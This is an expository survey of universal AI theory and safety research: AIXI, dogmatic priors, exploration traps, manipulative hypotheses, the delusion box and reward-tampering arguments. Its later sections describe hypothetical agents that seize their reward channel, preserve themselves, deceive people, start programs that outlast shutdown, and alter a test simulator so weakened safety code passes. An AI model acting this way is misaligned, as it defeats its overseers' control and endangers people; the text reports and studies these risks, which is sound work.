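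Hutter defined a computable variant of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. But Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a universal prior, which he calls the Gödel prior, that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

### Priors that rule out exploration

The theory depends on the universal machine $U$, which fixes the length of each program. The choice of $U$ matters little for prediction in the long run, because one universal machine can simulate another with a fixed number of extra bits, so changing the machine alters the total loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee that the choice of machine will matter little.

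A small example shows why. Each cycle the agent presses a left or a right button, and two hypotheses are in play. Under Benign, left pays 0.3 and right pays 1.0, always. Under Hell, left also pays 0.3, but the first press of the right button brings zero reward from then on, whatever the agent does. Benign is the truth. The prior gives Hell a weight of 0.9 and Benign 0.1, a ratio that corresponds to a program only about 3.2 bits shorter. Per cycle, over a long future, the agent expects:

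- left every time: $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$
- right every time: $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.1$

So it presses left and receives 0.3. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, even after a million cycles, and the agent keeps earning 0.3 per cycle when it could be earning 1.0. Pressing the right button once would show which hypothesis is true, but the agent believes there is a 90% chance that doing so would lose it all future reward.

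A pure predictor in this position would do no harm, since its forecasts for the left button are correct. If someone else pressed the right button, it would observe the result and immediately reject the Hell hypothesis. AIXI's own actions determine which data it gets, so it can keep a false belief by never taking the action that would refute it.

Leike and Hutter's theorem generalises the example. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then mix this environment with the ordinary mixture, giving it weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so the weight never changes. After a departure, the agent can get reward only under the ordinary mixture,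 which has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Total reward is at most 1, so the expected reward from departing is less than $\varepsilon$, and the agent keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. (The buttons above correspond to $\varepsilon = 1/9$.) They call this the dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell, meaning zero reward forever, makes AIXI conform to any ideology. It is still a universal prior in the full technical sense, with positive weight on every computable environment.

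Leike and Hutter's second construction makes every policy optimal, without using threats, for an agent that cares only about the first $m$ cycles. They define a machine that reads $m$ random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. The scrambled actions are random whatever the agent chooses, so its choices don't affect the reward it expects. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. They admit that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

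Scores on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depend heavily on the choice of universal prior. Under a suitable prior, any computable policy, even one that always presses left, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it is built on one universal prior and scored with another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

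AIXI also has a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy ever acts differently from the first, some environment leads both to that point and then rewards only the first policy's choice.

How much this should worry us depends on how likely someone is to pick such a machine by accident. On a machine that isn't biased towards particular environments, "zero reward forever if you press right" and "zero reward forever if you press left" have programs of about the same length, so their effects roughly cancel out. The dogmatic prior requires a machine that heavily favours one of them. But nobody has found a principled way to choose a natural machine, and the theorem shows that universality alone doesn't rule out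 the bad ones. Leike and Hutter still accept that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine.

### Exploration in a world with traps

Even without a hostile prior, AIXI may stop exploring too early. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it fails to become optimal in the long run in some computable environments. In a simplified example, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 and lever B has so far given nothing, so each try of B loses 0.5. B might start giving 1.0 at some later cycle, and AIXI gives some weight to every such possibility. These weights have a finite sum, so the total weight on the remaining possibilities shrinks towards zero as time passes, while the loss from trying B stays the same. With a fixed horizon, AIXI therefore stops trying B for good at some cycle $T$. An environment in which B starts giving 1.0 just after $T$ is computable, since its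 program only has to contain the number $T$. AIXI's experience there is the same up to that point, so it stops trying B and never discovers the higher reward.

Other agents face this difficulty too. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem that Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011. According to the theorem, no deterministic policy can guarantee that, in every computable environment, its shortfall will eventually stay below a fixed level smaller than 1/4, on a scale where the best conceivable future is worth 1. An agent that stops testing an action can miss an improvement, but one that keeps testing on a fixed schedule loses reward each time it tests.

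Randomness helps, as in Thompson sampling, where the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were true for a number of cycles, and then draws again. With the two buttons, each draw has a 10% chance of selecting Benign, in which case the agent presses right. After 50 draws, the chance that it has pressed right at least once is above 99%. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that such an agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every environment in its class. Leike and Hutter list other remedies, such as adding an exploration component or making the agent optimistic about actions it has not tried.

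But the same agent would press the right button if Hell were true, and would then receive no reward for the rest of time. It would still count as optimal by the usual definition, because that definition compares the agent with the best policy from the present history onwards, and no policy does better once the agent is in hell.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter made this into a general theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). Suppose an agent is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. As long as the reward it can expect stays clearly below the maximum, some hypothesis always implies that an untried course of action would yield more reward, and the agent must test it to meet the guarantee. If some courses of action are fatal, the agent will eventually try one unless it has already been incapacitated, so with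 probability 1 it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

The standard theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. This is often true in a simulated game, because someone can restart it. In a world with traps, AIXI's reluctance to explore protects it from real dangers, but it also loses reward by avoiding imaginary ones. Cohen and Hutter have designed pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor to avoid traps.

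### Hypotheses with agents inside them

Harmful hypotheses might also gain weight under an ordinary machine. Christiano's 2016 blog post *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* argued that some of these hypotheses contain agents with reasons to manipulate the predictor.

Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Life might evolve in one of these universes and build a civilisation with vast computing resources. Its members could work out that their universe is a hypothesis in the universal prior, and that whatever they write in some conspicuous place may count as that hypothesis's output. They could then predict what data people elsewhere are likely to feed into such a predictor, reproduce those data correctly for a long time, and change the forecast when doing so served their purposes.

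The weight given to the other universe's inhabitants depends on how long the hypothesis that includes them is, compared with the correct one. To predict the images from a camera, the correct hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and the camera's position in it. The rival hypothesis has to specify the other universe's laws and the place where its inhabitants write their output. They would choose a place that is easy to describe, and they would concentrate on data that somebody uses for important decisions. Christiano thought this choice of place might well shorten the rival hypothesis enough for it to dominate the prior's predictions in such cases.

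One reply appeals to the bound on log loss, which limits Solomonoff induction's excess loss to the length of the honest hypothesis's program. The manipulators must predict correctly to keep their weight, and each serious deception loses them most of it. But the bound doesn't account for the stakes of a forecast. Suppose the manipulators hold 99% of the weight and assign a probability of 1/1000 to an accident, while the honest hypothesis correctly assigns it a probability of 1. The mixture then gives the accident a probability of about 1.1%. When the accident happens, the predictor loses about 6.5 bits, which is well within the bound. The manipulators' share falls to about 9%, but only after the accident.

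Critics can also object that the manipulators would have to guess which universal machine somebody uses and which data that person feeds in. If they spread their efforts over many possibilities, each gets only a fraction of the weight. Nobody can calculate the program lengths that would decide the matter. The argument also relies on unlimited computation. A predictor with a realistic time limit could not run a universe long enough for anyone in it to evolve, so for real machines the argument is at most an analogy.

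### The case for favouring short programs

Christiano took the universal prior as given and examined what it contained. Other critics doubt there is a good reason to adopt it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights given to those environments.

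Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction converges on the truth because every hypothesis in its class has some positive weight, and that the proof would also work with any other positive weights. He also cites a theorem that one can write exactly the same class of predictors as mixtures with any computable weights, without referring to short programs in the formula. It is then unclear what simplicity contributes.

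Sterkenburg is equally sceptical of the claim that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard which practical methods should approximate. For any computable learning method, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. And every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. In his view, this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which needs little of the theory's mathematics to support it. He would rather see researchers ask what assumptions a particular learning method makes, neural networks included, and for which data those assumptions are appropriate.

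Ebtekar and colleagues cite Sterkenburg among the critics and offer an answer. They first argue that the past success of simple hypotheses can't justify favouring them. One can treat a lifetime of learning problems as one large problem, with each completed task as a data point. The counting argument from their puzzle with 19 numbers then applies again, and the learner can infer nothing about the next task from past ones unless it already favours some patterns.

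They therefore give up the search for simplicity in any absolute sense. A learner should favour predictors that are accessible, meaning that short instructions lead to them from the store of data it already has, which they call its vantage point and write $q$. If $M^q$ is Solomonoff induction with access to $q$, their bound on its loss against any rival program $p$, on any data $x$, is

$$\text{loss of } M^q - \text{loss of } p \;\le\; \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{a constant}$$

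The fraction compares the probability of $x$ with and without the rival's program added to the store. If adding it raises that probability from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-900}$, the program contains 100 bits of information about $x$ that the learner lacked, and the rival can win by about 100 bits at most. A second theorem shows that no short program can create such information, so a rival that wins by a wide margin must have had some of the answers built in.

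This bound is tighter than Solomonoff's, which grows with the full length of the rival's program. If that program contains an endless string of random digits, Solomonoff's bound places no limit on the rival's advantage. The digits don't loosen the new bound, because they contain no information about the data. Storing more text doesn't automatically help the rival either. Borges's Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular volume would be as long as the book itself.

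This is an improvement on the choice of machine. Someone who prefers another machine can put a program that imitates it into the store, and a short reference then replaces the long translation. The drawback is that the standard now varies with the learner. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and claim only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ will predict well.

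Sterkenburg's point about approximations still holds, however, because $M^q$ is as incomputable as the original, and they leave the trade-off between computing time and accuracy for others to analyse. Their theorem also covers only prediction, so it gives no protection against a dogmatic prior, under which an agent accurately forecasts the results of the actions it actually takes.

### A universal agent without a world model

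AIXI keeps a model of its environment and plans by working through it. Until recently, every agent with comparable guarantees also modelled its environment explicitly. Much practical reinforcement learning is model-free, which means that the system learns directly which actions pay, without learning to predict what they will lead to. Kim and Lee have now described a universal agent of this kind, AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. (Q is the traditional letter for the value of an action.)

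AIQI predicts a single number, the total reward that will follow an action over the next $H$ cycles, with later rewards counting for less. It rounds these totals to a fixed number of levels and inserts them into the record of its past. It then estimates the total for each available action using a mixture like Solomonoff's, but over ways of forecasting this number, without simulating the environment or searching through plans. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it acts at random.

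The total for AIQI's latest action is not available until $H$ further cycles have passed. Kim and Lee therefore insert totals only at every $N$th cycle, with $N$ at least $H$, and use $N$ separate predictors with staggered starting points so that one is always ready.

For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI with suitable settings provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value and stays there. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The proof's formulas then require AIQI to look 66 cycles ahead, distinguish 1,000 levels of reward and act at random about once in 1,000 cycles. AIQI also provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's standard, the best expected reward under the mixture of environments.

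The theorem assumes that the correct forecast is among those AIQI considers. This is hard to arrange because the reward that follows an action depends on what AIQI does next, which in turn depends on its own forecasts. A reflective oracle, a known mathematical device, satisfies the condition. Kim and Lee use the same method to repair an earlier proof about Self-AIXI, an agent that models its environment and its own behaviour but doesn't plan.

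AIQI lacks the guarantee that Hutter proved for AIXI on histories generated by another policy. Suppose action B leads to a room where the next action, C, wins a prize, but the policy that generated the history always chose D there and won nothing. AIQI learns that no reward follows B and gives B a low value. AIXI models the room, so if its hypotheses about the prize are correct, it can work out that B followed by C would win it.

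AIQI weakens the previous section's expectation that highly capable agents will have readable designs. Omohundro expected advanced machines to make their goals explicit, and AIXI's formula separates its world model from its choice of action. AIQI reaches nearly the same long-run performance without an explicit world model to inspect. Its guarantee does not protect against traps, because an agent that acts at random once in 1,000 cycles will eventually press every button, including the right-hand one in the Hell example.

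## Proofs about what a reward maximiser does to its reward and its off switch

In Hutter's formula, reward counts the same whether the agent gets it by doing a task or by interfering with the machinery that delivers it. An agent that learns how its surroundings work will also learn how that machinery works, and may find that tampering with it yields more reward than doing the task. Theorists have tried to establish when an ideal agent would tamper, and what the same reasoning implies about switching the agent off.

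### A device that rewrites observations

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device they called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the environment and can change every observation before the agent receives it. The agent programs the box itself, because each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different quantities:

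- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to pass a fixed test, the sooner the better. It has the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that passes.
- The prediction-seeking agent gains whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box produce something trivially predictable.
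- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It already knows what a box it has programmed will show, so the box's output teaches it nothing about the world outside. It avoids using the box consistently.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from working without it. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step, and not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box if $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and may do so at a lower probability. This threshold is about 0.67 if the average reward without the box is 0.5, and about 0.91 if it is 0.9. The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower probability when its goal is slow to reach, because each step of delay halves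 the value of success. If it can fake success with the box in 3 steps and real success takes 10, a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128, is enough.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing their code inside the environment, which could alter it. A reinforcement-learning agent that already gets full reward from the box can lose that reward only if something changes its program. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement program always sets the box to zero, the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all have rigorous proofs. The equivalence concerns an agent that already knows its environment, though they expected a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

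They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be best suited to general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. The recommendation is narrow, since such an agent must also survive to keep learning, and nothing in its utility function protects people from its experiments.

### How long a horizon makes tampering worthwhile

The delusion box works immediately, and the agent gives up nothing to use it. Real tampering would take time and might fail, so whether it increases the agent's expected reward depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

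Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while tampering gives zero reward for five steps and then 1.0 per step. Over $H$ steps, honest work yields $0.9H$ and tampering yields $H-5$, so tampering yields more when $H$ is greater than 50. If tampering succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise yields nothing, its expected reward is $0.95(H-5)$, which exceeds $0.9H$ only when $H$ is greater than 95. If the success probability is 0.9 or less, tampering never has the higher expected reward.

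Many reinforcement-learning systems train in episodes, with the environment and the reward total reset after each one. In a 40-step episode, even tampering that is certain to succeed earns a reward of 35, compared with 36 for not tampering, but in a 1,000-step episode it earns 995, compared with 900. The incentive to tamper therefore depends on the agent's horizon, which can be much shorter than the time it runs for. An agent that worked through a million 40-step episodes would still have no reason to tamper if it was indifferent to reward in later episodes.

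No particular length is safe for every agent, however. If a more capable agent needed only one step to tamper instead of five, tampering that was certain to succeed would earn more than honest work beyond 10 steps. A higher reward for honest work raises this threshold. If honest work earns 0.99 a step, five-step tampering earns more only beyond 500 steps when it is certain to succeed, and never earns more when its probability of success is 0.95.

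The forum essay *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that systems trained on very short tasks probably rely on rules of thumb, but argues that long and varied tasks strongly favour planning for reward. It adds that, as long as trainers can only reward behaviour, seizing control of the reward remains a way to get high reward, however long trainers have prevented it.

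### Why past rewards cannot settle the question

The calculation above assumes the agent knows that tampering will increase its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to find out whether it will.

Suppose a screen displays a number that accurately rates the agent's work, a camera reads the screen, and a computer passes the reading to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by supposing that reward depends either on how well it does the task or on the number the camera reads, even if that number isn't on the screen. As long as nobody has interfered with the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward equally well, so honest work never changes their relative weights. They disagree only about what would happen if, for example,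 the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, so the agent has to try something like that to learn which is right.

Cohen restated the paper's six assumptions, with his own odds that each fails, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human being.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them.
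3. It is unlikely to have a strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the number received.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

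Under the first four assumptions, the agent considers the number-received hypothesis, treats it as plausible and tests it. The test supports the hypothesis, because reward does depend on the number received. The agent then seeks lasting control over that number, which it can probably get under the fifth assumption. People would try to stop it, but under the sixth assumption they would lose.

The danger to everyone else comes from the agent's pursuit of lasting reward. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still raise the probability of receiving it tomorrow by using more resources to guard the equipment. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as a competition for energy that the agent would win, leaving people none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would likely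 be incompatible with humanity's survival.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the core of the argument using the example of a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to care about its trainer's games. The paper adds that even before an agent can tamper with its reward, the prospect of doing so later would give it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people.

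### Where the argument could fail

Cohen's conclusion is weaker than a theorem because four of his six assumptions contain "likely" or "probably". The assumptions also don't specify how large a bias or cost would stop the agent, though the earlier example can help to estimate this.

Suppose the agent gives the number-received hypothesis a weight of 1%, and testing it means giving up one step of honest reward, worth 0.9. If the test succeeds, tampering over the remaining $n$ steps brings $0.1n-5$ more reward than honest work. The test is therefore worthwhile when $0.01(0.1n-5)$ exceeds 0.9, which happens when $n$ is greater than 950. If the hypothesis requires a program ten bits longer than its rival's, its weight falls to about 1 in 1,000 and the threshold rises to about 9,300 steps. If the program is thirty bits longer, the threshold is about 10 billion steps. A moderate bias against the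 hypothesis therefore only delays the test for an agent with a very long horizon, but a large bias can prevent it in practice.

Cohen agrees that some agents would have a large bias. For a program that has only played chess, the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning produces reward is much simpler than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it, and the memory cell that records the result. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world must model that world anyway, and Cohen expects developers to supply many agents with pretrained models of it. The hypothesis about the memory cell then needs few additional bits.

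The assumption that the test sacrifices little reward may be the more vulnerable one. If the agent sees a 1% chance that its operators will notice the test and end all its reward, it expects to lose $0.009n$. Its expected gain, at a weight of 1%, is less than $0.001n$, so no horizon is long enough to justify the test. Cohen answers that a capable agent could look for a safer experiment, and that operators are unlikely to foresee and block every experiment that sacrifices little reward. He accepts that a short horizon would make the reward lost to experiments relatively large, and that an agent which has stopped learning could not use their results. He doubts that many developers would give up long-term planning or continual learning without a specific reason.

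An agent might also not explore even when exploration is worthwhile. Cohen's pessimistic agents behave this way, and a KL penalty that keeps a network close to a policy imitating humans could have a similar effect. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the assumption of rational exploration fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem. But he expects staying close to human behaviour to become much less useful once machines trained by reinforcement learning are better than humans in general.

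Some researchers deny that trained systems would aim at reward. Cohen concedes that a chess program could collect superhuman amounts of reward just by trying to win. His counterexample is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To play well, it has to work out what produces the score and then do that.

The last two assumptions concern power. Cohen has proposed sealing a human operator in a room with the AI until the episode ends, so that a theoretical argument could rule out interference with reward during the episode. He doesn't expect developers to adopt this widely unless regulation requires it. The sixth assumption is that the AI can beat humans. Cohen makes no claim about merely human-level machines, and he defines a dangerously advanced AI as one capable of taking over the world, so this assumption is nearly true by definition. Whether anyone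 will build such a machine remains an open question.

Cohen estimates the overall chance of existential catastrophe at 39% or more. He added up optimistic odds for every route to survival, including laws and their enforcement, so the figure depends as much on his judgement about governments and developers as on the strength of the argument about reward.

### How the range of rewards affects death

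Ring and Orseau's agents acted to survive because survival let them keep collecting reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that this behaviour depends on an apparently harmless choice of reward scale.

Martin and colleagues started from the fact that the universal prior includes programs that print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. Because of these programs, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that, for an agent maximising reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

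If an agent expects to earn 0.6 in each of ten remaining steps, living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth $-4$ while dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers death. If the agent couldn't die, the subtraction wouldn't change its decisions, because every course of action would lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which knows its environment, and whose rewards run from $-1$ to 0, will seek death. This result is about an ideal agent, but it shows that the desire to survive doesn't follow from maximising reward alone.

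AIXI also becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment without danger and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. It initially estimates a 5% chance of dying at the next step. After it has survived 50 steps, the weight on the dangerous environment is only about 0.5%, and the estimate falls to about 0.05%. If the environment really is dangerous, the true risk is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches zero along the agent's actual history regardless of the true risk, because the agent only observes its own survival. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it hasn't taken.

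### Interrupting an agent that learns

An operator often needs to stop a machine only temporarily. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Stuart Armstrong wanted an agent that could learn from experience without learning to avoid or seek such interruptions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists their paper among work on agents that might tamper with a shutdown signal.

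Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1.0 for fetching one from outside. When it rains, the operator stops it at the door and it gets no reward. If this happens on half its trips, the average reward for fetching is 0.5, so a robot that learns from such averages will stay indoors, in effect learning to avoid the operator.

Q-learning, a standard method, avoids this mistake because it values arriving at the door by the best action available there, which is to carry on, even if the operator forced the robot to stop. Fetching therefore keeps its value of 1.0. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in their sense, and that a simple change makes a related method, Sarsa, safely interruptible too. They also showed how to modify an ideal agent with unlimited computation to make it safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.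 Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt later studied environments in which someone may override an agent's actions. They found that some standard agents ignore this possibility, while the response of others depends on their training objective (summarised in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*).

An agent that ignores its off switch is safer than one that fights it, but Cohen argues that ignoring the switch would not contain a very advanced agent. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the switch won't guard it. But it may still start another program to secure its reward, and that program would keep running after someone turned the original agent off. The agent would still have reason to make its plans robust, because it can foresee other things that might shut it down, such as a power cut or a bomb.

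### Replacing reward with a utility function

If the problem is that the agent can seize its reward signal, one remedy is to remove the signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI to maximise a utility function over whole histories, and the percepts in those histories need not contain a reward.

The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility almost completely. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing eventually is better than never pressing, but waiting one more step is always better. They prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous.

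Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function over its observations instead of a reward signal, but it can still have a reason to deceive itself, and it uses the delusion box. A utility function over histories can also take account of actions, so a designer could give low utility to any history in which the agent programs the box. This works only if the designer can recognise such actions in advance. Cohen argues more broadly that to write the function, someone must know what each string of actions and observations implies about the state of the world, and that nobody can put that knowledge into a program.

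Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. If the model includes the delusion box, observations faked by the box no longer count as success. The proposal requires an accurate model, though Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The designer must also find the relevant objects inside the model, which was the unsolved part of Soares's diamond problem.

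Wyeth and Hutter generalise the agent so that its designer explicitly chooses its attitude to death, by assigning any utility to histories that end. They also question whether the universal prior's missing probability represents death. It could just as well represent ignorance, because some hypotheses stop making predictions.

Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes that every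 missing reward is the lowest the environment ever gives, which is 1, then always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses action 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they call their analysis exploratory.

### How much a designer would have to specify

An agent might cause harm without touching its reward channel, because its objective leaves out things its designers care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes, as opposed to those that judge actions directly, such as imitating a human. It gives the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then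 alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

In their model, the designer's true preferences are $r^*$ and the agent maximises a proxy $\hat r$ with full knowledge of its environment. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$. This threshold lies between what someone could achieve with an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network, and the much lower result of expertly optimising an arbitrary objective. Their main theorem states that avoiding catastrophe, on average over the possible preferences and environments, requires

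$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(V^\dagger\,\|\,v)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true preferences. On the right, $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over environments, and $v$ is the low value obtained by optimising an arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for its variability. $D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$.

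With a threshold of 0.5 and $v = 0.001$, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about the designer's preferences, or about 500 megabytes. If $p$ is one in a million, the bound falls to about 500 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, since they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. The theorem gives the formula, but the claim that the requirement is prohibitive depends on estimates like these.

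The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Human preferences are far more regular than this. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Their results therefore don't show how much a system could infer about human preferences from a large body of human text.

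Their third theorem concerns weaker optimisation. For any positive limit on the information in the proxy, and under a mild condition, some proxy lets a sufficiently restrained agent do better than an uninformed policy. The restraint is a KL penalty, similar to the one trainers use on language models. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and amount of restraint exist, but not how to find them.

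Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective that modern industrial methods produce. They are right that the proxy can come from code, human ratings or written principles, provided the other assumptions hold. But the model also requires an agent that maximises the proxy and an objective fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy a network with frozen parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimise such an objective. They leave open under what conditions such a network would be safe.

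## What the theory misses when the agent is part of the world

Any AI that people build will run on hardware that can overheat, lose power or break. AIXI's definition leaves out this hardware. The agent computes outside the world and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. Theorists call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. An embedded agent is part of the world it models, and that world can change or destroy it.

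AIXI can't give any weight to an exact description of a world that contains it, whatever it observes. Each of its hypotheses is a program, and a program that simulated such a world would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. The same is true of the computable variant AIXI*tl*, because it needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, while each of its hypotheses may run for only $t$ steps. If the limit $l$ on their length is 1,000 bits, AIXI*tl* runs more than $10^{300}$ times as long as any of them.

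The maxima in AIXI's formula cause a different problem, because they are calculated as if AIXI will make every future choice correctly, using a complete and accurate history. Suppose AIXI has learned that pressing a button ends all reward, and that someone may soon delete this fact from its memory. A physical machine might press the button after the deletion. But AIXI plans as if it will still remember, so the formula gives it no direct reason to protect the memory.

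### Could experience teach AIXI to avoid the anvil?

The forum entry *Anvil Problem* records Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". Nobody has proved this. AIXI gets no bonus for curiosity, so it would drop the anvil only if it expected to gain reward by doing so.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) sets out the dispute as a dialogue between Bensinger and an imaginary defender of AIXI. Part of it concerns whether AIXI can represent its own death. It can in a limited sense, because some of its programs stop printing percepts, and others print zero reward forever after some event. Bensinger argued that such programs would have little weight, because among the programs that match everything AIXI has observed so far, one with a special rule for the anvil is longer than one that carries on as before.

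The number of additional bits can change AIXI's decision. Suppose AIXI expects a total future reward of 100 and assigns a 1% chance to smashing its case raising this to 150. The expected gain is about 0.5. If the rule "the anvil ends everything" adds 10 bits, its weight is about 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss is only 0.1, so AIXI drops the anvil. With only 5 additional bits, the expected loss rises to about 3, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone.

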